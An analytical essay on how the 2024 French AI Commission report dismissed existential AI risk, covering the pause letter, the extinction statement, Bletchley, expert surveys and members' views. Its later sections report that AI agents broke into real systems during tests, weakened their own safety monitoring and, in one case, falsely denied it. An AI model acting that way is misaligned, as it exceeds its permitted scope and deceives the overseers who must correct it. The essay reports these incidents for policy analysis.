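# How the 2024 French AI Commission report argued against existential AI risk

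## What was the French AI Commission, and what was the debate on extinction when it began work?

The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle was a panel of fifteen experts, appointed by Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, that advised the French government on artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2023 to March 2024. Its chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. On 13 March 2024 the Commission gave the French president its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, a plan covering training, investment, data, computing power and international rules. The first part of the report answers twelve questions that a member of the public might ask about AI, most of them on topics such as jobs, art, the environment or the power of large companies. Two concern fear of AI and the prospect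 of machines smarter than people, and in its answers to these the Commission took a position in a debate about human extinction that had started before its first meeting.

That argument grew louder with the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code after training on large amounts of data. *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), the official English version of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, illustrates the process with a user who types "France is a major". The language model splits the words into small units called tokens and, based on its training data, assigns a probability to each plausible next token, such as "country", "center" or "player". It outputs one of them, then repeats the calculation for the next token.

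Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its power to shape its future. Extinction is the clearest case, but the definition also covers a future in which people survive under machines they can never again switch off. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats it as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, limit or undo the unwanted results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, class it as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and separate it from malicious use. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), researchers still have a limited understanding of how a system's own capabilities and propensities would contribute to it. Loss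 of control overlaps only partly with existential risk, because it could be brief and local, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could kill millions without it. AI safety is the research field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

### The mandate and the working method

On 28 August 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised a gathering of French business leaders that she would set up an AI panel, and she did so on 19 September. The press release from her office, the Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), calls it a committee on generative AI, a narrower name than the one it later took. Borne wanted concrete proposals within six months so that the government could adapt the national AI strategy it had begun in 2018.

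Her office said France needed to train more people in AI, invest so that French innovation could make its mark abroad, and develop rules for each sector to guard against abuses (*dérives*). The release also lists subjects that AI had opened up, including ethics, productivity, work, the organisation of companies and the industrial and digital sovereignty of states. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, and the closest it comes is the reference to abuses. Aghion announced that the panel would study the effects of AI on growth, employment and inequality, and would look for ways to close the gap with American and Chinese investment. The Commission later summed up its task in the government's words, to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution".

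The members were still free to consider extinction. By its own account, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission set its own programme of work and reached its conclusions independently of the government and parliament. The mandate probably explains much about how the members spent their time, but it did not require them to take a particular view on extinction.

The Commission's fifteen members met weekly with fifteen rapporteurs, all serving in a personal capacity. They held 23 plenary sessions in the 25 weeks between the Commission's installation and the delivery of its report. By its own count, the Commission also held 600 hearings with experts and interested parties and heard from some 200 people or bodies that contacted it unprompted. Another 7,000 people contributed through Agora, the French government's app for consulting citizens. The members gave the finished text their "general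 approval", and the Commission described the result as a majority consensus, so individual members may not have agreed with every statement in it.

The Commission made 25 recommendations. SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from the Sorbonne's AI centre, lists the seven priorities, from a national training plan to a diplomatic initiative on the world governance of AI. The Commission put the cost at about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or 0.3% of total public spending, though its itemised table adds up to €27 billion, or €5.4 billion a year. Technological and industrial investment takes 45%, and the largest single item, €7.7 billion, would help build a European industry for AI chips. Another 35% would bring AI into services for citizens, such as health care and schools. Governance at French, European and world level accounts for 1%,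 but that share is a poor measure of how much the members cared about it, since setting up an international body costs far less than building chip factories. Two weeks after delivering the report, the co-chairs presented their conclusions to members of parliament at a hearing whose record the Assemblée nationale keeps.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public texts from the spring of 2023 shaped the debate before the Commission began work. The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to start. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and a week later Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. It now has 31,810 signatures.

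The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, independently audited and strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real content from synthetic, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

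The letter gave its reasons as a series of questions. Should people let machines flood the news with propaganda? Should they automate all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk "loss of control of our civilization"? The letter does not use the word "extinction", although the question about replacement comes close to the idea. Its notes cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI, as well as work by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The concerns were wide-ranging enough that a person could sign because they were worried about elections or employment, without holding any view on human survival.

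The signature total makes it seem clearer than it is who stood behind the letter, and is better evidence of public alarm than of expert opinion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. But the letter had leaked early on social media, and people had added false names, as pranks or with worse motives. The institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Bengio did sign, as Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

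The institute also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It proposed using the total amount of computation in a training run as a workable proxy for a model's power. Some critics feared that rival countries would catch up, but the institute replied that six months was too short for that.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On the *Statement on AI Risk* web page, the organisers say they kept it short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would show them how many others shared that concern.

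Bengio signed this one too, as did Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. So did the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Another signatory was the French Turing laureate Joseph Sifakis, of the national research centre CNRS and the university in Grenoble. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers checked names by email or personal contact, and that no leader from Meta had signed. The AI news site The Decoder also noted Meta's absence, singling out Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, whom Borne would appoint to the Commission less than four months later.

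People often mention the pause letter and the extinction statement together, but only the letter proposes a specific response. It sets out which training runs should pause, for how long, and what should happen if the laboratories refuse. Because the statement only ranks a danger, the head of a laboratory could sign it and still approve a training run bigger than GPT-4's, which the letter was meant to prevent. That may be part of why so many executives signed it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were silent on the pause letter when Fortune reported on it, but two months later executives from all three signed the statement.

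The statement is short and gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone, so its force comes almost entirely from the people who signed it. For a government panel with no settled view, the list of signatories was good evidence that many leading researchers took the danger seriously, but the statement gave the panel little to examine. The arguments were in books and papers of the kind that the pause letter cites.

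Critics already objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both rejected the choice between the two concerns. The institute listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms it wanted tackled. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks in the press release for the extinction statement.

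### What France accepted at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, six weeks after the Commission began work. France, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed a common declaration there.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in which systems do something other than what people want. They were most worried about cybersecurity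 and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction, and its phrase "issues of control" is milder than "loss of control" and could cover anything from a stubborn software fault to a catastrophe.

France's commitments under the Declaration were soft, with no deadline, no penalty, and no level of capability at which a government must act. The governments resolved to identify risks of common concern, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and support an international research network. They also resolved to develop domestic policies in proportion to the risk, with better evaluation methods and tools for safety testing. They agreed that approaches could differ between countries and that governments should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" style of regulation. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a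 spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed joint work on the risks that "certain Frontier AI models could cause" and offered to host the next in-person summit.

On the second day France joined a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union in backing tests of new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments accepted responsibility for seeing that outside evaluations of frontier models took place, with attention to national security, public safety and harm to society. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". Ten companies took part, including Meta and the French start-up Mistral AI, both of which had a senior figure on the Commission.

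The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses stronger language, reporting that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". But Britain wrote it as host, so it is weaker evidence than the Declaration of what France accepted. It also records disagreement over which risks should come first. Some participants suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and others argued over whether open-source models add to the danger or help researchers reduce it. The summit left both matters to later meetings in South Korea and France.

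The summit agreed on a scientific review of frontier AI, led by Bengio with an advisory panel from the participating countries. The review became the *International AI Safety Report*, which still lists France among the countries with a nominee on the panel. The Declaration placed no duty on the Commission. The government had signed it, and the Commission's members still had more than four months to reach their own view.

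## Does the Commission's reasoning about extinction hold?

The Commission makes five claims against letting extinction risk steer AI policy (pages 29 to 31 and 63 to 64 of the English version). The first is that today's AI will not end humanity. The second is that people also feared trains and electricity, and societies learned to live with both. Third, there will be many tools that use AI, with different risks, rather than a single "AI" to fear. Fourth, machines will overtake people gradually. Fifth, the gravest dangers are hypothetical and may never come about, so they call for vigilance but cannot be the "alpha and omega" of a country's approach. The first claim looks right even at the end of 2026. The comparison with trains is the weakest, and whether the other three claims hold depends on how much they are meant to prove.

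### Present models and future policy

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote that no AI was "yet capable of surpassing human intelligence in all tasks", let alone of threatening humanity's existence. Few signatories of the extinction statement would have disagreed, since they were worried about future systems. The Commission planned for future systems too. It proposed five years of spending, including money for a European chip industry that would take most of that time to get going. The models of early 2024 are not enough to determine how dangerous the models of 2028 will be or how much computing power they will need. The Commission looked ahead when it planned for computing power, but it based this argument about danger on existing models.

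The phrase "let alone" also implies that a system would have to beat people at everything before it could endanger them all. That seems wrong. The Commission itself quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on how machines struggle with what people find easy. A system could be very bad at folding laundry and still be better than anyone at breaking into computers or persuading people, which matter far more for escaping control.

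The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is a Paris organisation that promotes AI safety in France and Europe. Its note *Pour une IA française tournée vers l'avenir* objected that the Commission had ignored the move to autonomous agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a forum post from the summer of 2024, criticised the Commission more broadly for treating current capabilities as "a fixed point" and giving no thought to future ones. Its author was working with the French government on AI governance at the time.

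The report does consider future AI. The Commission asked whether France should prepare for an AI smarter than people, and answered yes. It expected models that would reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, and, by the end of the decade, assistants that would support people in every task, at home and at work. But it failed to apply this forecast to its answer some thirty pages earlier on whether to fear AI, which discusses only the systems of the day.

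In its forecast, the Commission predicted machines that outdo people in more and more areas, but it never asked there whether people would still be able to correct them. It did describe a dystopian future, in which information bubbles weaken democracy, many workers find themselves out of place, and a handful of companies absorb most of the value in the economy. In each case, people still control the machines and either use them badly or share the gains unfairly. CeSIA's objection about agents is strongest against this forecast, because the assistants the Commission had in mind do tedious jobs and help with decisions, and none is given a goal to pursue unsupervised.

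The best reply is that the Commission wanted its measures evaluated continuously, with a review every year, or twice a year if innovation stayed very fast. It also wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems to "anticipate the emergence of new risks". The members admitted that they could not predict the future and that some of their proposals would prove wrong. Given that uncertainty, frequent revision is more sensible than a confident forecast in either direction.

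But revision helps only if there is still time to act when evidence of danger appears. A government can change a tax credit in one budget, but it needs years to train evaluators or negotiate binding standards with other countries. The Commission also tied the faster timetable to the general pace of innovation, and it named no capability or type of incident that would make France give loss of control a higher priority. The review clause is therefore a partial answer to CeSIA. It shows that the members expected circumstances to change, but it leaves a later government to decide, without guidance, what would justify concern.

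### Trains and electricity, or bombs and viruses?

On fear of AI, the Commission wrote that the situation was "not very original", because every technology that transformed daily life had frightened people. Some nineteenth-century critics thought the speed of trains would blind passengers. That was nonsense, but railways did cause serious accidents, and people long considered tunnels unhealthy and even dangerous. In 1900 people feared electrocution in the street. *Introduction to French AI Policy* describes this passage as a comparison with earlier overblown fears. That description is a little unfair, because the Commission called some of the old fears imaginary and others "very real", and concluded that AI needs a proportionate response.

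However, the comparison fails as an argument about extinction. Those industries became safer largely because people survived to learn from accidents, as when engineers and ministers improved railway signals after a derailment. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias. Any society that can list the technologies it once feared must have survived them all, so the list would look the same whether the danger had been tiny each time or the society had been lucky.

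The extinction statement compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Commission mentions this comparison, although its footnote wrongly cites the pause letter. The Commission does not explain why the comparison is mistaken. It remarks that the extinction of mankind "is no mean feat!" and moves on to opinion polls and railways.

One can make a decent case for comparing AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are built to destroy, while a language model can help a doctor or a pupil. Bomb-makers need rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights once its developer publishes them. A state that treated every AI product like plutonium would lose most of the benefits and probably still fail to control it. Electricity is the better guide for questions of adoption and everyday safety.

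Engineered pathogens come closer to the feared case, because they copy themselves and one release can spread across the world. But loss of control is a worry about machines that pursue objectives, and viruses, warheads and locomotives don't pursue any. The Commission's own definition of AI systems includes this feature. It describes them as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, "respond to a given set of objectives" and influence their surroundings.

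Elsewhere in the report, the Commission seems to have recognized the difficulty of relying on precedents for AI. When discussing international AI governance, it considered parallels with climate and energy but found them insufficient because AI "cannot conform to a previous model". It is hard to see why this would be true of the institutions that govern AI but not of its risks.

### Many tools, few models

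The claim that there will be "not 'one AI'" but many tools comes with a sensible example. An AI tool in health care carries different risks from one in online advertising, so each needs its own precautions. Governments regulate most products this way, and the example usefully corrects stories about a single supercomputer that becomes conscious.

But many of these tools share a model. The Commission explains in its introduction that developers can train one general-purpose model on a huge amount of data and then adapt it to many tasks. If that model has a flaw, the hospital's product and the advertiser's product may both inherit it. The Commission worried a good deal about this kind of dependence as an economic danger. It warned that AI might become the platform on which companies build all other digital services, and it asked who would control that platform. It did not apply the same thinking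 to safety. Its diagram of risks lists "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", but the text below explains neither. The second is the closest the diagram comes to loss of control.

AI agents make it harder to see AI as a set of separate tools. CIANum, France's council on AI and digital technology, has begun a series of notes on agents. Its *Small agents, big questions* describes the shift from chatting with an AI to entrusting it with specific, varied and complex tasks. The council's fuller note ranks agents by how independent they are. Software that reads figures off an invoice or keeps a car in its lane ranks low. At a higher level, one agent collects a bank customer's identity papers, another verifies them, a third prepares the credit decision, and a person approves the result. The next level is semi-autonomous software that takes the initiative.

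This scale partly supports the Commission. The same model may be harmless when it reads invoices and risky when it acts without approval, so rules have to cover the use as well as the model. But the tools in the bank example are no longer separate. A mistake by the first agent passes to the second and third, and the human at the end sees only a finished file. An agent that can use other software is also much less tied to one sector. A health care regulator and a finance regulator could each do their job well and still miss a fault that appears in both sectors.

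One hopeful version of the argument is that competing systems might check one another, so that no single failure would be fatal. This is possible, but it requires the systems to fail in different ways, and companies train them by similar methods on much the same text. The Commission did not make this argument, and its description of AI as many tools does not show that systems would check one another.

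### How fast is gradual?

The Commission expected machines to surpass people gradually, "over an uncertain timeframe", and said that "superiority will not be sudden". It offered no model or data for this. The closest thing to evidence is its remark that the mass arrival of self-driving cars keeps being delayed, but that example concerns robots in the physical world more than software.

Even gradual progress in AI can be too fast for laws, testing and international agreement to keep up. The main reason to think it might be is that AI can help to build better AI. CeSIA's *La dernière invention ?* quotes a warning about this from the International AI Safety Report. If each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, decades of expected progress could fit into a few years. CeSIA acknowledges that scientists disagree about whether AI will soon replace AI researchers altogether,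 but says that a majority find this at least plausible.

The Commission's own chapter on growth contains the premises of this argument. In it, the Commission suggested that AI might automate the production of ideas and so permanently raise the growth rate, by an amount nobody could quantify. If AI can speed up research in chemistry and materials, it can presumably speed up AI research too, but the Commission doesn't make this connection in its passage on machine superiority.

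Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

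A month earlier, however, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had climbed at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Then, at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

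These findings need not conflict. They come from different companies and different measurements, and a model whose loss falls seven times faster does not improve at useful work seven times faster. OpenAI's figures also come from tests on its own code, so they may be less informative about other abilities. The literal claim that superiority would not be sudden still holds, since neither company described an overnight jump. But it is reassuring only if gradual progress leaves time to react, and METR's figure is a good reason to doubt that anyone can count on having that time. DeepMind's steady index is the best evidence to the contrary, though it covers only one laboratory up to October.

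### How much attention does an uncertain but total loss deserve?

The passage on fear covers extinction in the last few sentences of a paragraph about systemic risks, where the Commission wrote that the prospect could not be the alpha and omega of AI policy. Almost nobody had asked for it to be. The extinction statement had only ranked the risk alongside other global dangers, and a government can have a pandemic plan without basing its whole health policy on it. A risk can deserve much more than part of a paragraph without guiding all of AI policy, and the Commission's argument doesn't help decide how much attention extinction should get.

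The Commission left out the largest survey then available on how likely experts think the loss is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, appeared in January 2024, two months before the Commission reported. In the autumn of 2023, while the Commission was at work, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up.

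The result did not depend on one phrasing of the question. Grace and colleagues wrote four versions and gave each participant two. For every version, a majority of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and between 38% and 51% of them put it at 10% or more.

The same researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without disruption. But when Grace and colleagues asked instead when every human occupation would be fully automatable, the even-chance date was 2116. Logically the two dates should be close, so a gap of almost seventy years shows how much the answers depend on wording. Both dates were earlier than in the previous survey fourteen months before, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations.

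An earlier survey shows how unsteady such forecasts are. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports answers from 2019, newly contacted researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. People who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The median chance of an "extremely bad" result was 2%. The rise from 2% to 5% does not establish a trend, because the questions differ and the 2019 one asked how human-level AI would turn out once it existed.

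There are few newer polls of researchers on extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the audience of a Harvard debate, who gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event. People who choose to attend a debate on existential risk are hardly a fair sample. The organisers had also changed the question and offered ranges to tick, so the result is weak evidence of expert opinion.

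The 5% is a rough measure of how worried the field was, because building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation, and most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited did not reply. It was still the best such measure in existence, and citing it would have changed the tone of the Commission's answer. The Commission did report that 68% of French people, 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese wanted a pause in AI development, and it used these polls to illustrate a mixture of fascination and fear. Readers could easily have concluded that the public was worried and specialists were not.

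The simplest way to weigh an uncertain loss is to multiply its probability by its size. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A sceptic who thinks the survey's figure is fifty times too high, and puts the chance at 0.1%, still gets eight million. By this arithmetic, calling the risk "hypothetical" is a weak reason to dismiss it, because the expected loss is large even at a much lower probability. Counting future generations would make the total far larger.

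Taken alone, though, the method can justify too much, because someone can always invent a catastrophe terrible enough to outweigh every ordinary concern, however improbable it is. When setting a budget, it is more useful to estimate how much a given measure would *reduce* the risk. If France spent the whole governance share of the Commission's plan, about €270 million over five years, and this lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. That is about €34,000 per life, much less than rich countries spend to prevent a road death. If the money lowered the chance by only one in a trillion, the cost would be about €34 billion per life, and the money would be better spent on hospitals.

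Nobody knows which of these is nearer the truth, and this is the strongest point in the Commission's favour. A government can believe that a danger is grave and still have no idea what to do about it. The Commission asked for a capacity to evaluate advanced systems and for national and international governance, which are reasonable requests for someone in that position, so counting its sentences on extinction understates what it proposed. But uncertainty about remedies is a reason to fund research into them. It does not support the Commission's stated reason, that the danger itself might never materialise, which is also true of most things people insure against.

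### What has happened to control since 2024

When the Commission wrote its report, loss of control was mostly a matter of theory and laboratory demonstrations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most careful general assessment since then, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. These findings deserve some weight because the writing group included both Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI is a normal technology, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI progress might suddenly accelerate. They support the Commission's view of present systems but weaken the assurance that France could wait for its own tests to warn of danger.

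Later in the year, companies began to disclose failures outside the laboratory. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

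The incidents bear out the warning about agents, and they make "many tools" a poor description of systems that can leave the setting their operators chose for them. The human error and the false briefing also matter. A defender of the Commission could call the incidents accidents with a powerful tool, much like an early railway crash, and point out that people found the fault and reported it. That reading has some merit and fits the idea of gradual progress, in which small failures come before large ones. But the comparison with a railway is limited because, unlike a train, an AI system can weigh evidence about where it is and carry on regardless.

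By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A few days later it added two in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

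A count of 19 cases means little unless we know how many million tasks the agents completed, and a company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't. The cases are better evidence of what kind of failure happens than of how often it happens. Weakened monitoring is a particular problem for the Commission's position, which relied on people noticing new risks in time.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because it judged the models not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave. It called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

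The Commission had said much the same about the models of 2024, for the same reason. More than two years later, METR, an independent evaluator, still thought the strongest systems it reviewed were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But if that is because their abilities are limited, the safety margin shrinks as models improve, and the Commission itself expected them to get much better. METR also said it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A government that followed the Commission's advice to review its strategy every six months would have to rely on similar tests.

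## Who wrote the report, and what did they think of extinction risk?

Where the Commission gave no data for its judgements about extinction, readers had little except its members' standing to help them assess those judgements. The French Prime Minister's office named all fifteen members on 19 September 2023.

| Member | Post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist, professor at the Collège de France |
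| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board of the École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | Chair of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor, expert member of the culture ministry's copyright council |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon, co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
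| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive of the industrial software company Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral AI |
| Cédric O | Consultant, former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of PRAIRIE, a public AI research institute in Paris |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary of CFDT Cadres, a union for managers and professionals |
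| Martin Tisné | Co-founder of the Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

These descriptions are incomplete. Julia was also chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault. O had advised Mistral since it was founded and owned shares in it, which his entry does not mention.

In *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, the slides for a talk in Shanghai, Varoquaux (2024) counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society. He didn't say who belonged where. The academics are presumably Aghion, Bensamoun, Ryl and himself, in which case he must have counted O and either Bouverot or Babinet as executives to reach eight. The number of executives is less useful for the question of extinction than the number of members with ties to companies that trained large general-purpose models, because some executives' companies,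 such as a sports retailer, had little to gain or lose from how governments treat extinction risk. Four of the fifteen members had such ties. Barral, LeCun and Mensch worked for these companies, and O had a stake in one of them.

Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc led the team of rapporteurs as general rapporteurs. In a French official inquiry, the members decide the direction and approve the conclusions, while rapporteurs typically organise hearings, gather evidence and prepare drafts. The two men were evidently important to the report, since Varoquaux lists them directly after the co-chairs and ahead of the ordinary members when he cites it in *AI: from tech to public policy*, a later set of slides. The members approved the text collectively, so its remarks on extinction cannot safely be attributed to any one of them.

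### Five members on machines smarter than people

LeCun had the longest public record on the subject. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and by 2023 he was probably the best-known scientist who disagreed with them about extinction. That June he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto. In October, a month after joining the Commission, he told the Financial Times that the discussion was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

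He also argued that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, since the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful. In his view, a machine would have only the goals its designers gave it, and engineers could build in guardrails to limit how it pursued those goals.

Russell and others usually reply that a machine could seek power without wanting to dominate. Access, money and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a harmless goal hard enough may still seek them. The security tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026 fit this reply better than they fit LeCun's argument, since the Claude models broke into real systems while pursuing the task their testers had set. But these break-ins were far from a takeover, and LeCun could answer that language models lack the kind of guardrails he wants to build.

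LeCun expects machines to overtake people eventually, but Mensch rejected the idea altogether. In April 2024, a month after the Commission reported, he told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most tasks at least as well as people. Mensch said he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, an update of an April 2024 article, noted that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his scepticism.

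This is a poor argument. People can test whether a machine can do a lawyer's or a chemist's work, and nobody's religion affects the result. Mensch himself took AI's abilities seriously. In the same interview he said workers would have to retrain within about two years, faster than in earlier industrial revolutions. He seems to have objected more to his American rivals' grand language than to any particular forecast.

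Julia's view starts from what the word "AI" means. In 2019 he published a book called *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). He made a milder version of the point at the employers' conference where Borne promised to set up the panel. According to Medef's *Revivez #LaREF23* (2023), he said the best definition of AI was a toolbox containing many tools. He was not talking about extinction there, but the Commission used the same idea to calm fears of AI, and people who think of AI as a set of tools will not worry much about it escaping human control.

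Varoquaux's view is the hardest of the five to determine. In his slides for Shanghai, he describes AI as a gradual evolution in technology and a long revolution in everyday life, and calls some of the dangers of past inventions "fantasized". Yet he included "critical emergent behavior" in his list of systemic risks, alongside concentrated power, disrupted labour markets, weaker cultural diversity and the use of electricity. He then devoted slides to misinformation, privacy, bias, energy and concentrated power, but none to emergent behaviour. He apparently thought it belonged on the list but that other risks deserved the time.

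In the later slides, Varoquaux added some personal views that are darker than anything in the Commission's text. He suggested that oligarchies discard people, including members of the elite, once they no longer need them, and that the owners of AI platforms could sell influence over everyone else. A society in which a few rulers no longer need the rest could be permanently bad for most people. That is closer to existential risk than his dismissal of "fantasms" suggests, although people, rather than AI, would still be in charge. He also described a "battle" of narratives between techno-optimists and doomers, and took neither side.

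Bouverot's best-documented remarks show what she thought governments should focus on at an AI summit. As President Macron's special envoy for the summit that France hosted in February 2025, she told members of parliament that the aim after Bletchley had been to make the subject "plus concret" (more concrete). According to the Assemblée nationale's record, this meant showing how people use AI in health, industry, climate work and education. Someone could hold that preference and still believe the risk of extinction is real.

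The other ten members signed the report, but its authors called it a majority consensus, so a signature is poor evidence of what any one member believes about extinction.

Even the outspoken members gave conflicting reasons for dismissing extinction risk. LeCun argues that people will know how to control machines smarter than themselves, whereas Mensch considers such machines a religious fantasy. The Commission expected machines to surpass people gradually, so it sided with LeCun on this point. LeCun and Mensch's agreement is less persuasive than it looks, because if machines did surpass people across the board, Mensch's reason would no longer apply and safety would depend entirely on whether LeCun's guardrails worked.

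### The charge of conflicts of interest

The campaign group Pause IA attacked the Commission's membership in the fourth chapter of *IA : nos craintes pour la France*, its critique of the report. It objected that the Commission included people from Meta, Google and Mistral but no AI safety researcher, and that Cédric O had lobbied on the EU AI Act.

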